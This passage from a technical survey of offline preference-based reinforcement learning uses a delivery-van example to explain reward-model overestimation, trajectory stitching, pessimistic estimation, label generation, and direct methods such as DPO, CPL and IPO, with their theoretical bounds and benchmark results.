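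Which policy is truly best doesn't depend on the reward labels, so random errors in them are about as likely to lower that policy's estimated return as to raise it. But training chooses a policy for its high estimate, which favors policies whose returns are overestimated. Suppose training compares 100 policies that are all worth 50 points, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4. The largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the chosen policy appears to be worth about 60 points. With 1,000 policies, the largest error averages about 3.2 standard deviations. If one of the original 100 policies were really worth 55 points, it would have the highest estimate only about one time in eight. Similar policies share many of their errors, which weakens the effect, but training searches through far more than 100 policies.

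Errors also build up along a trajectory. Suppose the reward model gives 0.05 too much for every step that a van spends in a bus lane. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying there indefinitely adds

$$0.05\times(1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots)=\frac{0.05}{1-0.99}=5$$

If the penalty for a hard brake is five points, the points gained by driving in the bus lane offset one hard brake. Unlike a constant added to every step, this reward error does harm even when all trips have the same length, because a van can collect more of the mistaken reward by changing how it drives.

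### Joining trips that do not belong together

Many offline algorithms, including Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), can do better than any trip in the log by trajectory stitching. They join the start of one recorded trip to the end of another that passes through the same state. For example, one van may leave the depot smoothly, pass a junction and then get stuck, while another leaves badly, reaches the same junction and finishes well. A policy can learn to start like the first van and finish like the second. When the rewards are correct, stitching is a large part of the advantage of offline reinforcement learning over imitation.

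Stitching together parts of recorded routes can go wrong when rewards are estimated. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which every route starts at point 1 or 2, passes through 3 or 4, and ends at 5 or 6. The log contains four routes: 1–3–5, 1–4–6, 2–4–5 and 2–4–6. The best route from point 1 is 1–3–5. Going from 4 to 5 earns a true reward of 2, but the reward model estimates 3, which makes 1–4–5 look better than 1–3–5. An algorithm that stitches will join the first half of 1–4–6 to the second half of 2–4–5 and choose this worse route, which was never compared with any other because it isn't in the log.

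Ordinary pessimism does not prevent this, because the log contains both the step from 1 to 4 and the step from 4 to 5. Labels are scarce, but a method based only on how often an action occurs in the log cannot detect that.

Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, limits stitching early in training and allows more of it later. It uses a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from recent states and actions and from the total reward still to come. During training, that total comes from the rest of the same recorded trip. If an engineer requests a high return from point 1, the model therefore imitates 1–3–5, since the other recorded trip from there ended at 6 with a lower total. DTR works in four steps:

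1. It fits several reward networks, puts each network's outputs on a common scale, averages them and relabels the log.
2. It trains the Decision Transformer to imitate the recorded actions. Alongside, it trains a Q function, which estimates the long-run return from taking an action in a state.
3. It adds the Q function to the policy's training objective with a weight that starts at zero and rises steadily. The policy first learns to copy high-return trips and only then starts to combine them.
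4. When the policy runs, it proposes an action for each of five target returns, from half to twice the highest return in the log, and takes the one with the highest Q value.

The final step again picks the largest of several estimates, but the largest of five independent normal errors averages only about 1.2 standard deviations.

Tu and colleagues tested DTR with preferences from crowdsourced annotators. They used nine logs of simulated robots walking, hopping or running, and six of a simulated hand handling objects. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 an expert.

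| Method, using a fitted reward | Locomotion, average | Hand tasks, average |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.29 | 38.10 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.49 | 41.29 |
| Earlier combination of Decision Transformer and Q function | 78.32 | 41.10 |
| DTR | 82.88 | 49.11 |

Keeping the weight on the Q function constant lowered DTR's score on the locomotion logs to 79.63, and removing the rescaling of the reward networks lowered it to 80.30, both still above the 77.42 of the best previously published method. When Tu and colleagues used the benchmark's true rewards instead, rescaling made performance worse, so its benefit seems specific to estimated rewards. On one log of the hand turning a pen, the plain Decision Transformer scored 104.6 and DTR scored 86.6.

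These results show that the combination works well on average, but they support the stitching explanation only indirectly. Tu and colleagues did not count how often each method joined the wrong segments, and they took some of the competing methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods.

### Estimating the reward pessimistically

Another response is to apply pessimism to the reward itself. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) first study single decisions, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the standard logistic (maximum-likelihood) fit approaches the truth for the combinations of features that the comparisons test. But they construct a problem with four actions in which taking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least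 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The loss from a pessimistic version shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

The standard fit can overrate a route that has been compared only once. In a simple case, the van company compares routes A and B a thousand times and routes C and B once, and C wins that single comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising C's reward always makes that result more probable, so the fit raises it to whatever ceiling the engineer has set. The company then sends every van along C. But if C is really one point worse than B, it still had a 27 per cent chance of winning its only comparison. Another thousand comparisons between A and B would not correct the mistake, because they don't involve C.

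The pessimistic method keeps every reward that is plausible given the labels. It scores each policy by its lowest expected return under those rewards and chooses the policy with the highest score. C has won only once, so its reward is very uncertain and its lowest plausible value is poor. The company therefore stays with A or B.

This removes the overestimation term from the loss. If the true reward is among the plausible ones, a policy's lowest plausible return cannot exceed its true return. With exact optimisation, the remaining loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true return and its lowest plausible return. For linear rewards, when the comparisons test every relevant combination of features, Zhu and colleagues bound the loss with high probability by

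$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))-v\right]\right\|$$

Here d is the number of features, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C depends on the range of possible rewards. The last factor measures coverage. In it, φ holds the features of the best policy's action, v is a reference point such as the most common features in the data, and Σ records how much the compared options differed along each feature. The factor is large when the best policy depends on differences that the comparisons rarely tested. The bound does not depend on how well the data cover other policies.

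Pessimism would also solve the earlier two-feature example, where the labels fix only the sum of the weights on progress and speed. The good run scores 1 under every reward that fits the labels, while the spinning run scores 0 when the weight on speed is zero, so the good run has the higher worst-case score. But if an engineer approximates the worst case by training several networks, and each learns weights of (0.5, 0.5), the networks all give the same scores and rank the spinning run higher.

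Zhu and colleagues note that their exact method may be impossible to run with neural networks. They suggest instead using existing offline algorithms such as IQL, or adding a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Their analysis therefore gives another reason to use that penalty.

### What the comparisons must cover

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to tasks with many steps and to general reward functions, including neural networks. They keep the set 𝓡 of all rewards that explain the labels almost as well as the best fit does, and then choose

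$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\left(J(\pi;r)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(\tau)]\right)$$

The method subtracts the average return of a reference set of trajectories because preferences only provide information about differences in return. If those trajectories come from the policy that produced the log, the guarantee includes doing at least as well as that policy.

To compete with a better policy, the method generally needs the log to cover that policy's whole trajectories. Suppose a delivery passes 20 junctions, and at each one the logged vans independently took the best turn half the time. A policy that always takes the best turn does so twice as often as the log at each junction, but it follows the complete route 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. Zhan and colleagues prove that the gap between per-step and whole-trajectory coverage can grow exponentially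 in this way. They also prove that per-step coverage is not enough in general, even when the return is a sum of step rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites this result as evidence that learning offline from preferences is strictly harder than learning from observed rewards.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that, under narrower conditions, step-by-step coverage of the best policy is enough. The return must be a sum of step rewards, and both trajectories in each pair must come independently from the same behaviour policy. This is compatible with the result from Zhan and colleagues, because they allow the two trajectories to come from different sources and measure coverage for only one. Random pairs from one fleet, all running the same software, fit the narrower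 conditions.

When only whole trajectories are labeled, the number of trajectories needed for a task with H steps grows in the worst case as H⁴, compared with H³ when the log records each step's reward. For 100 steps, that is roughly a hundredfold difference. Far more trajectories are needed when success requires every step to succeed and the log records only the overall result. In the worst case, a 20-step task of this kind requires at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the expected loss below one eighth of the value of a success.

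Zhan and colleagues also consider comparisons between two actions in the same state. They assume the labeller judges each action by the best return obtainable after it, so the fitted function estimates the optimal advantage, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The data must cover the states the best policy visits and the actions it takes there. Every available action must also have some chance of appearing as the other action in each pair. The company can arrange this because it decides which alternatives to show the labeller. No action is then as poorly tested as route C, so the method does not need pessimism. The guarantee also assumes that the best action is rarely almost tied with another, and labellers must judge consequences they do not see.

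### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered behaviour even when that behaviour is good, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. The vans will not use route C even if it is a real shortcut that won its only comparison on merit. The company can buy more labels for recorded trips along C, but there is little to compare if the log holds only one such trip. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on the rate of their pessimistic method by more than a constant factor. In an easier case, though, pessimism can be the wrong choice.

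Finding the worst plausible reward for every possible policy is also computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues propose replacing the strict limit on plausible rewards with a penalty. The theory assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that labellers follow the assumed preference model. If either assumption fails, the lowest plausible return can still be higher than the true return.

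### Filtering labels that the model generates

More labels would shrink the set of plausible rewards, and a reward model can generate them cheaply. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LEASE*, begin with 100 labelled pairs instead of the 2,000 in the benchmark they use:

1. They fit three reward networks to the 100 pairs and train other networks on the log to predict the next state.
2. They use those predictions to simulate new trajectories under the current policy.
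3. They label pairs of simulated trajectories with whichever preference the reward networks find more probable.
4. They keep a pair only if the average probability of that preference is above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the networks' probabilities have a standard deviation below 0.05 or 0.08.
5. They retrain the reward networks on the original and generated labels, and train the policy on the relabelled log.

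Their generalisation bound shows why the filter matters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's expected loss on new pairs satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}\le\hat{\mathcal{L}}+\eta\,\Omega+4\hat{\mathfrak{R}}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

The first term on the right is the training loss. The second is ηΩ, where η is the largest share of generated labels that may be wrong and Ω is the largest possible loss on one pair. The third term grows with the flexibility of the reward model. N_l and N_u are the numbers of original and generated pairs. For δ = 0.05, the last term falls from 0.41 with 100 pairs to 0.04 with 10,000, but generating more pairs does not reduce ηΩ.

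On three hand tasks, the filter raised the share of correct generated labels only slightly, from 85.4 to 87.4 per cent. The bound takes the error share η as given. The filter checks only whether the networks are confident and agree, so wrong labels can pass if all three networks have learned the same misleading feature.

Liu and colleagues also bound how far the final policy can fall below the policy that produced the log. The part due to reward errors contains the factor

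$$\frac{1+\mathscr{C}(\hat\pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

where 𝒞(π̂) compares the average reward error on the steps that the new policy takes with the average error on the log. At a discount factor of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 100, the same accumulation as in the bus-lane example. Unlike the pessimistic bounds, this one depends on how well the data cover the chosen policy. Since training selects that policy for its high estimated reward, the company cannot know the ratio beforehand.

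Liu and colleagues trained policies with IQL and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions outside the log:

| Algorithm and tasks | 2,000 labels | 100 labels | 100 labels with LEASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, locomotion | 64.5 | 59.4 | 64.4 |
| IQL, locomotion | 77.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| CQL, hand tasks | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| IQL, hand tasks | 70.1 | 67.1 | 71.3 |

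On locomotion tasks, LEASE closed almost all of the gap for CQL but very little of it for IQL. On one hopping log, IQL scored 94.3 with 2,000 labels and 55.9 with LEASE. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to logs with a narrow range of behaviour, which also makes the generated trajectories less varied.

A stricter filter has a similar drawback, because it discards varied pairs along with wrong ones. With CQL, raising the confidence threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the score on a walking task from 78.4 to 70.6 but raised it on a pen task from 127.0 to 130.6. A company that cannot test its policies would struggle to choose the right threshold.

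### Discounting uncertain values more heavily

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit how errors build up. It trains several reward networks and a value function for each, then lowers the discount factor at the steps where the value estimates disagree most. Discount factors between 0.7 and 0.8 at those steps worked well. If a discount factor of 0.8 applied at every step, the constant error of 0.05 would add up to 0.25 instead of 5. An uncertain step keeps its own estimated reward, but the estimated rewards after it count for less, even where they reflect real rewards.

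OPRIDE also selects which trajectories to compare, using the pairs for which the value functions' estimates of relative value differ most. With ten comparisons per task, it averaged 65.3 on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, compared with 57.0 for the best competing method and 30.4 for OPRL.

In tests on seven tasks, a standard fitted reward averaged 45.8. Lowering the discount while choosing comparisons at random raised the average to 58.1, with gains on six tasks. Using OPRIDE to choose the comparisons as well raised it to 83.5, so most of the improvement came from better labels. On a separate pushing task, OPRIDE scored 59.1, but the same offline algorithm scored 57.5 with a reward of zero at every step.

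## Training a policy on preferences without a reward model

In the standard pipeline, optimising a policy against a learned reward model tends to exploit the model's mistakes. Direct preference training removes that separate optimisation step. Its best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), relies on algebra that expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so the policy can also serve as the reward.

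### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the objective that engineers were already using to fine-tune language models with a learned reward. In each state s, the policy should earn a high reward without moving far from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(s,a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}\right]$$

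The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different, and β controls how strongly this difference is penalized. For a language model, s is a prompt and a is a whole response. For the van company, s could be a delivery order and a could be the choice of route.

Both terms are averages over the new policy's actions, so they combine into one:

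$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because it doesn't sum to one over the actions. Dividing it by its sum, Z(s), makes it one:

$$\pi_r(a|s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals β log Z(s) − β KL(π‖π_r). The policy affects only the second term, which is largest when the divergence is zero, so the optimal policy is π_r. If the reference policy picks the main road and the back road equally often, and the main road's reward is 2 points higher, the optimal policy takes the main road 88 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time with β = 0.5.

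This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(s) is a sum over every possible action, and for a language model that means every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solve it for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}+\beta\log Z(s)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. If both options start from the same state, both rewards contain the same β log Z(s), and it cancels. What remains is the logistic loss from reward fitting, with a log-ratio of policies where the reward used to be. Writing π_θ for the policy in training, a⁺ for the preferred option, a⁻ for the rejected one and σ for the logistic function, the DPO loss is

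$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity inside σ is the margin. It starts at zero because training begins from the reference policy, and at that point each pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If training doubles the probability of the preferred route and halves that of the rejected one, with β = 0.5, the margin rises to 0.69. The predicted chance of the recorded preference is two thirds, and the pair's loss falls to 0.41. Each pair's influence on the update shrinks as its margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make a language model degenerate.

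### The steps that disappear

The van company's pipeline had four steps: collect labels, fit a reward, relabel the log, and run offline reinforcement learning. DPO still needs the labels, but it uses the reward-fitting loss to fit a policy instead of a reward network. That policy is already optimal for the reward it implies, so the company doesn't need to relabel the log or run reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making training much simpler to implement and more stable.

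DPO still involves a reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. They prove that it can represent any reward up to a term that depends only on the state, and this term affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. So if the labels determined a single best-fitting reward, and both methods had flexible enough models and perfect optimisation, DPO and the two-stage pipeline would produce the same policy and share any mistake in that reward.

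The two differ in practice, and an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues helps to explain why. They trained a language model to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, using a sentiment classifier both to label the preference pairs and to measure the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, at the same divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's score. Using the true score removed reward-estimation error from PPO, so DPO's lead in that comparison came from easier optimisation.

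### Preferences over many steps

DPO treats a whole response as one action, so the normalising terms cancel when it compares two responses to the same prompt. They generally don't cancel when it compares two van trips, because the trips pass through different states and each state has its own normaliser.

Comparing two actions in the same state restores the cancellation. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2025) make this comparison at every recorded state in *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They also object that DPO's binary label does not show how much better one action is, so their method fits the size of the difference. But it relies partly on a Q function trained on recorded rewards, which the van company does not have.

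Contrastive preference learning (CPL) handles whole segments by changing the assumption about how people choose. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, adopt the regret model, under which people compare the optimal advantages of the actions in each segment. They also give the policy a small bonus for staying random, with weight α. In that setting, a known result links the optimal policy to the advantage:

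$$\pi^*(a|s)=e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$$

Substituting the right-hand side into the regret model removes the advantage and leaves a loss on the policy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^+|s_t^+)-\alpha\sum_{t}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^-|s_t^-)\right)\right]$$

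Suppose two segments have two steps each, with α = 1 and no discounting. If the policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the rejected segment's actions 0.5 and 0.2, the products are 0.4 and 0.1, so the predicted chance of the recorded preference is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80 per cent. DPO is the special case of CPL in which each segment has one step and both start in the same state. Gong and colleagues build their safety method on a version of CPL that compares the policy with a reference policy.

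CPL also removes one ambiguity of fitted rewards, which is that a constant can be added to every step's reward without being detected. A CPL policy's action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they cannot all rise together. Hejna and colleagues prove that the advantage implied by a CPL policy is always the optimal advantage for some reward, though with few labels it may be the wrong reward.

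Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) was tested on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with segments of 64 steps and labels computed from the regret of a fully trained policy. When each segment appeared in only one comparison and the policy received positions and speeds as input, CPL beat implicit Q-learning (IQL) with a fitted reward on five tasks. With camera images and equally sparse comparisons, the two methods performed about the same, but CPL trained 1.6 times as fast and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for IQL with a fitted reward. CPL also gained more from additional comparisons of the same segments, which a written rule can supply with almost no extra work.

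### Estimates that replace the reward model

With only 100 or 500 human labels per log, Hejna and colleagues first trained a network to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. They then used its predictions to label the rest of the log for CPL. These are the normalised scores they report, beside two methods that fit a reward and run IQL:

| Log | Fitted reward | Preference Transformer reward | CPL |
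|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL performed poorly on the second log. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the log's labels did not fit the regret model, because one person produced them using a pre-planned set of rules. If they are right, a handcrafted signal can violate the assumption behind a direct method as well as that behind a reward model.

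The preference predictor comes from Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), which An, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. DPPO has three stages:

1. It trains the predictor on the labelled pairs. An extra term keeps the prediction near 50 per cent for two segments that almost entirely overlap, since without it the predictor's answers could swing widely between them.
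2. It draws pairs of segments from the unlabelled log and labels each pair with the predictor's choice.
3. It trains the policy so that its actions are closer, on average, to the recorded actions in preferred segments than to those in rejected ones.

DPPO has no reward model, but it still trains a preference predictor on scarce labels and relies on its predictions for unlabelled data. The predictor labels whole recorded segments, so its mistakes reach the policy as wrong labels. They can't add up along a route that joins parts of different trips, as reward errors do in Tu and colleagues' stitching example.

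DPPO averaged 78.8 over six locomotion logs, compared with 67.8 for IQL with a Preference Transformer reward and 82.7 for IQL with the true reward. On two logs of a simulated hand turning a pen, DPPO averaged 75.7, while IQL scored 48.0 with the fitted reward and 52.6 with the true one. Reward errors cannot explain why DPPO beat IQL with the true reward. An and colleagues suggest that long-run values become difficult to learn when the hand has 24 joints to control. The comparisons are also noisy. On the Walker medium-replay log, IQL with the Preference Transformer reward scored 43.3 in An and colleagues' runs, with a standard deviation of 39.8, but 76.6 in Hejna and colleagues' table.

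Kang and colleagues replace the reward with a learned target in their method, OPPO. An encoder network compresses each recorded trajectory into a list of numbers, z, called a context. The policy learns to reproduce each trajectory from its context. Separately, OPPO uses the preference labels to search for an ideal context, z\*, that lies closer to the contexts of preferred trajectories than to those of rejected ones. When the policy runs, it receives z\*.

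A Decision Transformer works similarly, but receives only a target return. Kang and colleagues argue that one number per step carries too little information for some tasks, such as those where the value of an action depends on what happened earlier. A context can carry more, and OPPO never maximises a reward that might have loopholes. It still has to estimate z\* from the labels, and how the policy behaves when given z\* depends on how well it generalises from the contexts in the log.

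Unlike DPO, binary reward labelling keeps the reinforcement learning and removes only the reward-fitting step. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of a preferred trajectory a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected one a reward of −1. Any offline algorithm can then train a policy on the labelled trajectories.

Xu and colleagues prove that giving every step +1 in a preferred trajectory and −1 in a rejected one explains the recorded preferences as well as possible when no state-action pair occurs twice in the data and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Raising the preferred trajectory's total reward relative to the other's always makes the recorded preference more probable, and nothing else in the data constrains the individual steps. The proof does not solve credit assignment. If a careful ten-minute drive with one late brake lost its comparison, every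 step gets −1. The offline algorithm has to offset these penalties by finding similar careful driving in trips that won.

For nine locomotion logs, a program sampled preference labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Total scores across the nine logs were 587 with binary labels, 506 with a fitted reward and 765 with the true reward. The fitted reward outperformed binary labels on two of the nine. Even without a separately fitted reward, some offline algorithms still learn an estimate, because they fit their own reward model to the rewards they receive, and others fit a value function.

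### How many labels each approach needs

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare how far the two approaches fall short of the best policy. They assume single decisions, labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and perfect optimisation. The true reward is a weighted sum of d_R features. The policy is loglinear, which means that its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P features, apart from the normaliser. With n labels, and leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for coverage, the errors from estimation are of order

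$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}}_{\text{reward model}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{d_P}{\beta n}}_{\text{DPO}}$$

DPO's error depends on β because its implicit reward is β times a log-ratio. A mistake of 0.1 in that reward becomes a mistake of 0.1/β in the policy's log-probabilities, so a small β magnifies it. A large β holds the policy near the reference even when a better policy lies further away. The two-stage approach can avoid this restriction by setting β close to zero once the reward is fitted. In DPO, β has to balance the two effects, and the best choice is of order √(d_P/n), which makes the error √(d_P/n).

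Suppose the van company has 10,000 labels, a reward with 100 features and a policy with 400. With a reward model, the error is 0.1. With DPO, the best β is 0.2 and the error is 400/(0.2 × 10,000), or 0.2. DPO would need 40,000 labels to reach 0.1. Once β is tuned, DPO needs d_P/d_R times as many labels as a reward model, so the reward model needs fewer whenever the reward has fewer features than the policy.

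In driving, the reward plausibly has a lower dimension than the policy. A few quantities such as speed, hard braking and distance to cyclists may describe what the company wants, while the policy has to choose an action at every junction. Nika and colleagues extend their bounds to tasks with many steps and predictable transitions, where they expect the difference in dimension to be larger. When the dimensions are equal, the tuned bounds have the same order, and which approach does better depends on the omitted constants.

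### When no model in the class fits

The advantage can reverse if the true reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Let ε be the largest error of the best such approximation. Nika and colleagues' bound for the two-stage approach increases by 2ε, which more labels do not reduce. Their bound for DPO increases by the smaller of 2ε and a term of order β times the divergence between the best loglinear policy and the ideal regularised one. This second term shrinks as labels accumulate because the tuned β does.

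With ε = 0.15, a divergence of 1 and the same dimensions as before, the bounds compare as follows, again ignoring constants and the cost of staying near the reference policy:

| Labels | Reward model, reward in class | DPO, reward in class | Reward model, reward outside class | DPO, reward outside class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
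| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

Tien and colleagues' robot feeding task shows that a reward model can be unable to represent the true reward even when a policy can still perform the task. Hiding what happened to the food ruined the fitted reward, but a policy could still learn the task from the true reward. Nobody tested DPO on this task, so it is unknown whether DPO would have avoided the problem.

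The reversal works only if the policy class contains a policy close to the ideal one. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work by Gopalan and colleagues on the case where the policy is too restricted for its implicit reward to match the reward behind the preferences.

Wills and colleagues study preferences that no score can explain. Suppose people prefer trip A to trip B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C equally often. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each preference corresponds to a score difference of 1, so A must score 2 more than C, and people should prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. If the real figure is 73 per cent, no three scores fit, even though the ranking is consistent. Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of options. The sums are all zero only when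 a score exists. They show that a larger network can remove the error caused by limited capacity but not the error caused by this mismatch. DPO has the same limitation as an explicit Bradley-Terry reward model because it also compares options by differences in a score.

### Errors that direct training keeps

Poor coverage harms direct methods because their losses depend only on the options in the comparisons. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected routes a probability of 0.10 each, and DPO changes these to 0.05 and 0.01. The preferred route is now five times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss falls. But both have become less likely, which Wills and colleagues note can happen, and 0.14 of the probability has moved to routes that nobody compared. A policy can also raise the ratio of preferred to rejected and still choose the rejected option more often than the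 preferred one, if the reference policy favoured it strongly enough.

CPL has the same weakness. Its loss stays the same when the summed log-probabilities of both segments rise or fall by the same amount, so many policies fit the labels equally well, and some of them favour actions that are missing from the log. Hejna and colleagues adapt a remedy from DPPO and multiply the rejected segment's sum by a factor λ below one. With α = 1 and λ = 0.5, raising both sums from −4 to −2 lowers the loss from 2.13 to 1.31. The modified loss therefore favours policies that stay with recorded actions, including some from rejected segments.

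*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) adds pessimism to DPO without a reward model. Its method, PEPO, trains several policies on separate parts of the data and combines them by a worst-case rule that favours behaviour they agree on. PEPO's guarantee, which applies to problems small enough to list every state and action, requires the data to cover only one policy well, whereas DPO's guarantees require coverage of all policies.

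Spurious correlations also remain a problem without a reward model. In the earlier log, where progress always equalled speed, the labels were consistent with weights of (0.5, 0.5), which score the good run 1 and the spinning run 2. Suppose DPO learns an implicit reward with those weights, from a reference policy that spins in 1 per cent of runs and otherwise makes a good run. By the formula for π_r, the new policy spins in about 3 per cent of runs if β is 1, and in 60 per cent if β is 0.2. A policy network may generalise differently from a reward network, but the labels contain no information that would make it generalise correctly.

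When a policy is trained directly on preferences, wrong labels affect it directly. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, cite realistic labeller error rates of 5 to 38 per cent. Their method, SARA, ignores how trajectories were paired, learns a joint representation of all the preferred ones, and rewards behaviour for resembling it. Its scores stayed stable with up to 20 per cent of labels wrong, while some competing methods' scores fell by as much as 73 per cent on particular datasets. Since SARA uses a reward, these results suggest that resistance to wrong labels depends more on how a method uses the comparisons than on whether it has a reward.

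### Labels without noise

A written rule removes random labelling errors, but this creates a difficulty for DPO. If people split 80 to 20 over a pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, where the predicted split matches. A rule splits 100 to 0. The Bradley-Terry model gives a probability of exactly 1 only when the score difference is infinite, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows:

| Margin | Predicted probability of the rule's choice | Loss |
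|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Raising β doesn't help. It reduces the change in probabilities needed for a given margin, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the rejected option's probability towards zero. How far the policy goes depends on the learning rate and on when the engineer stops training. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) points out that human data can produce the same effect, because most datasets contain each pair only once, so a single answer looks like a certain preference.

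Knox and colleagues observe that a separate reward model can also approach noiseless labels by scaling its rewards up. But the engineer can cap or rescale those rewards before optimising the policy, as binary reward labelling does by limiting them to +1 and −1. DPO has no stage between fitting and optimisation where this could be done.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, change the objective instead. They separate two approximations in the standard pipeline: that numerical rewards can stand in for pairwise preferences, and that a reward model stays accurate on behaviour outside its data. DPO avoids the second but keeps the first. Their Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) avoids both by maximising the probability of being preferred, minus the KL penalty. That probability cannot exceed 1, so even a certain preference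 has a limited pull against the penalty. The resulting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right],\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+|s)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-|s)}$$

With β = 0.5, the target for h is 1, so the odds of the preferred option over the rejected one should rise by a factor of 2.7. With β = 0.1, the target is 5 and the factor is 148. The loss penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short of it, so β again has its intended effect. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that in a small synthetic test, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

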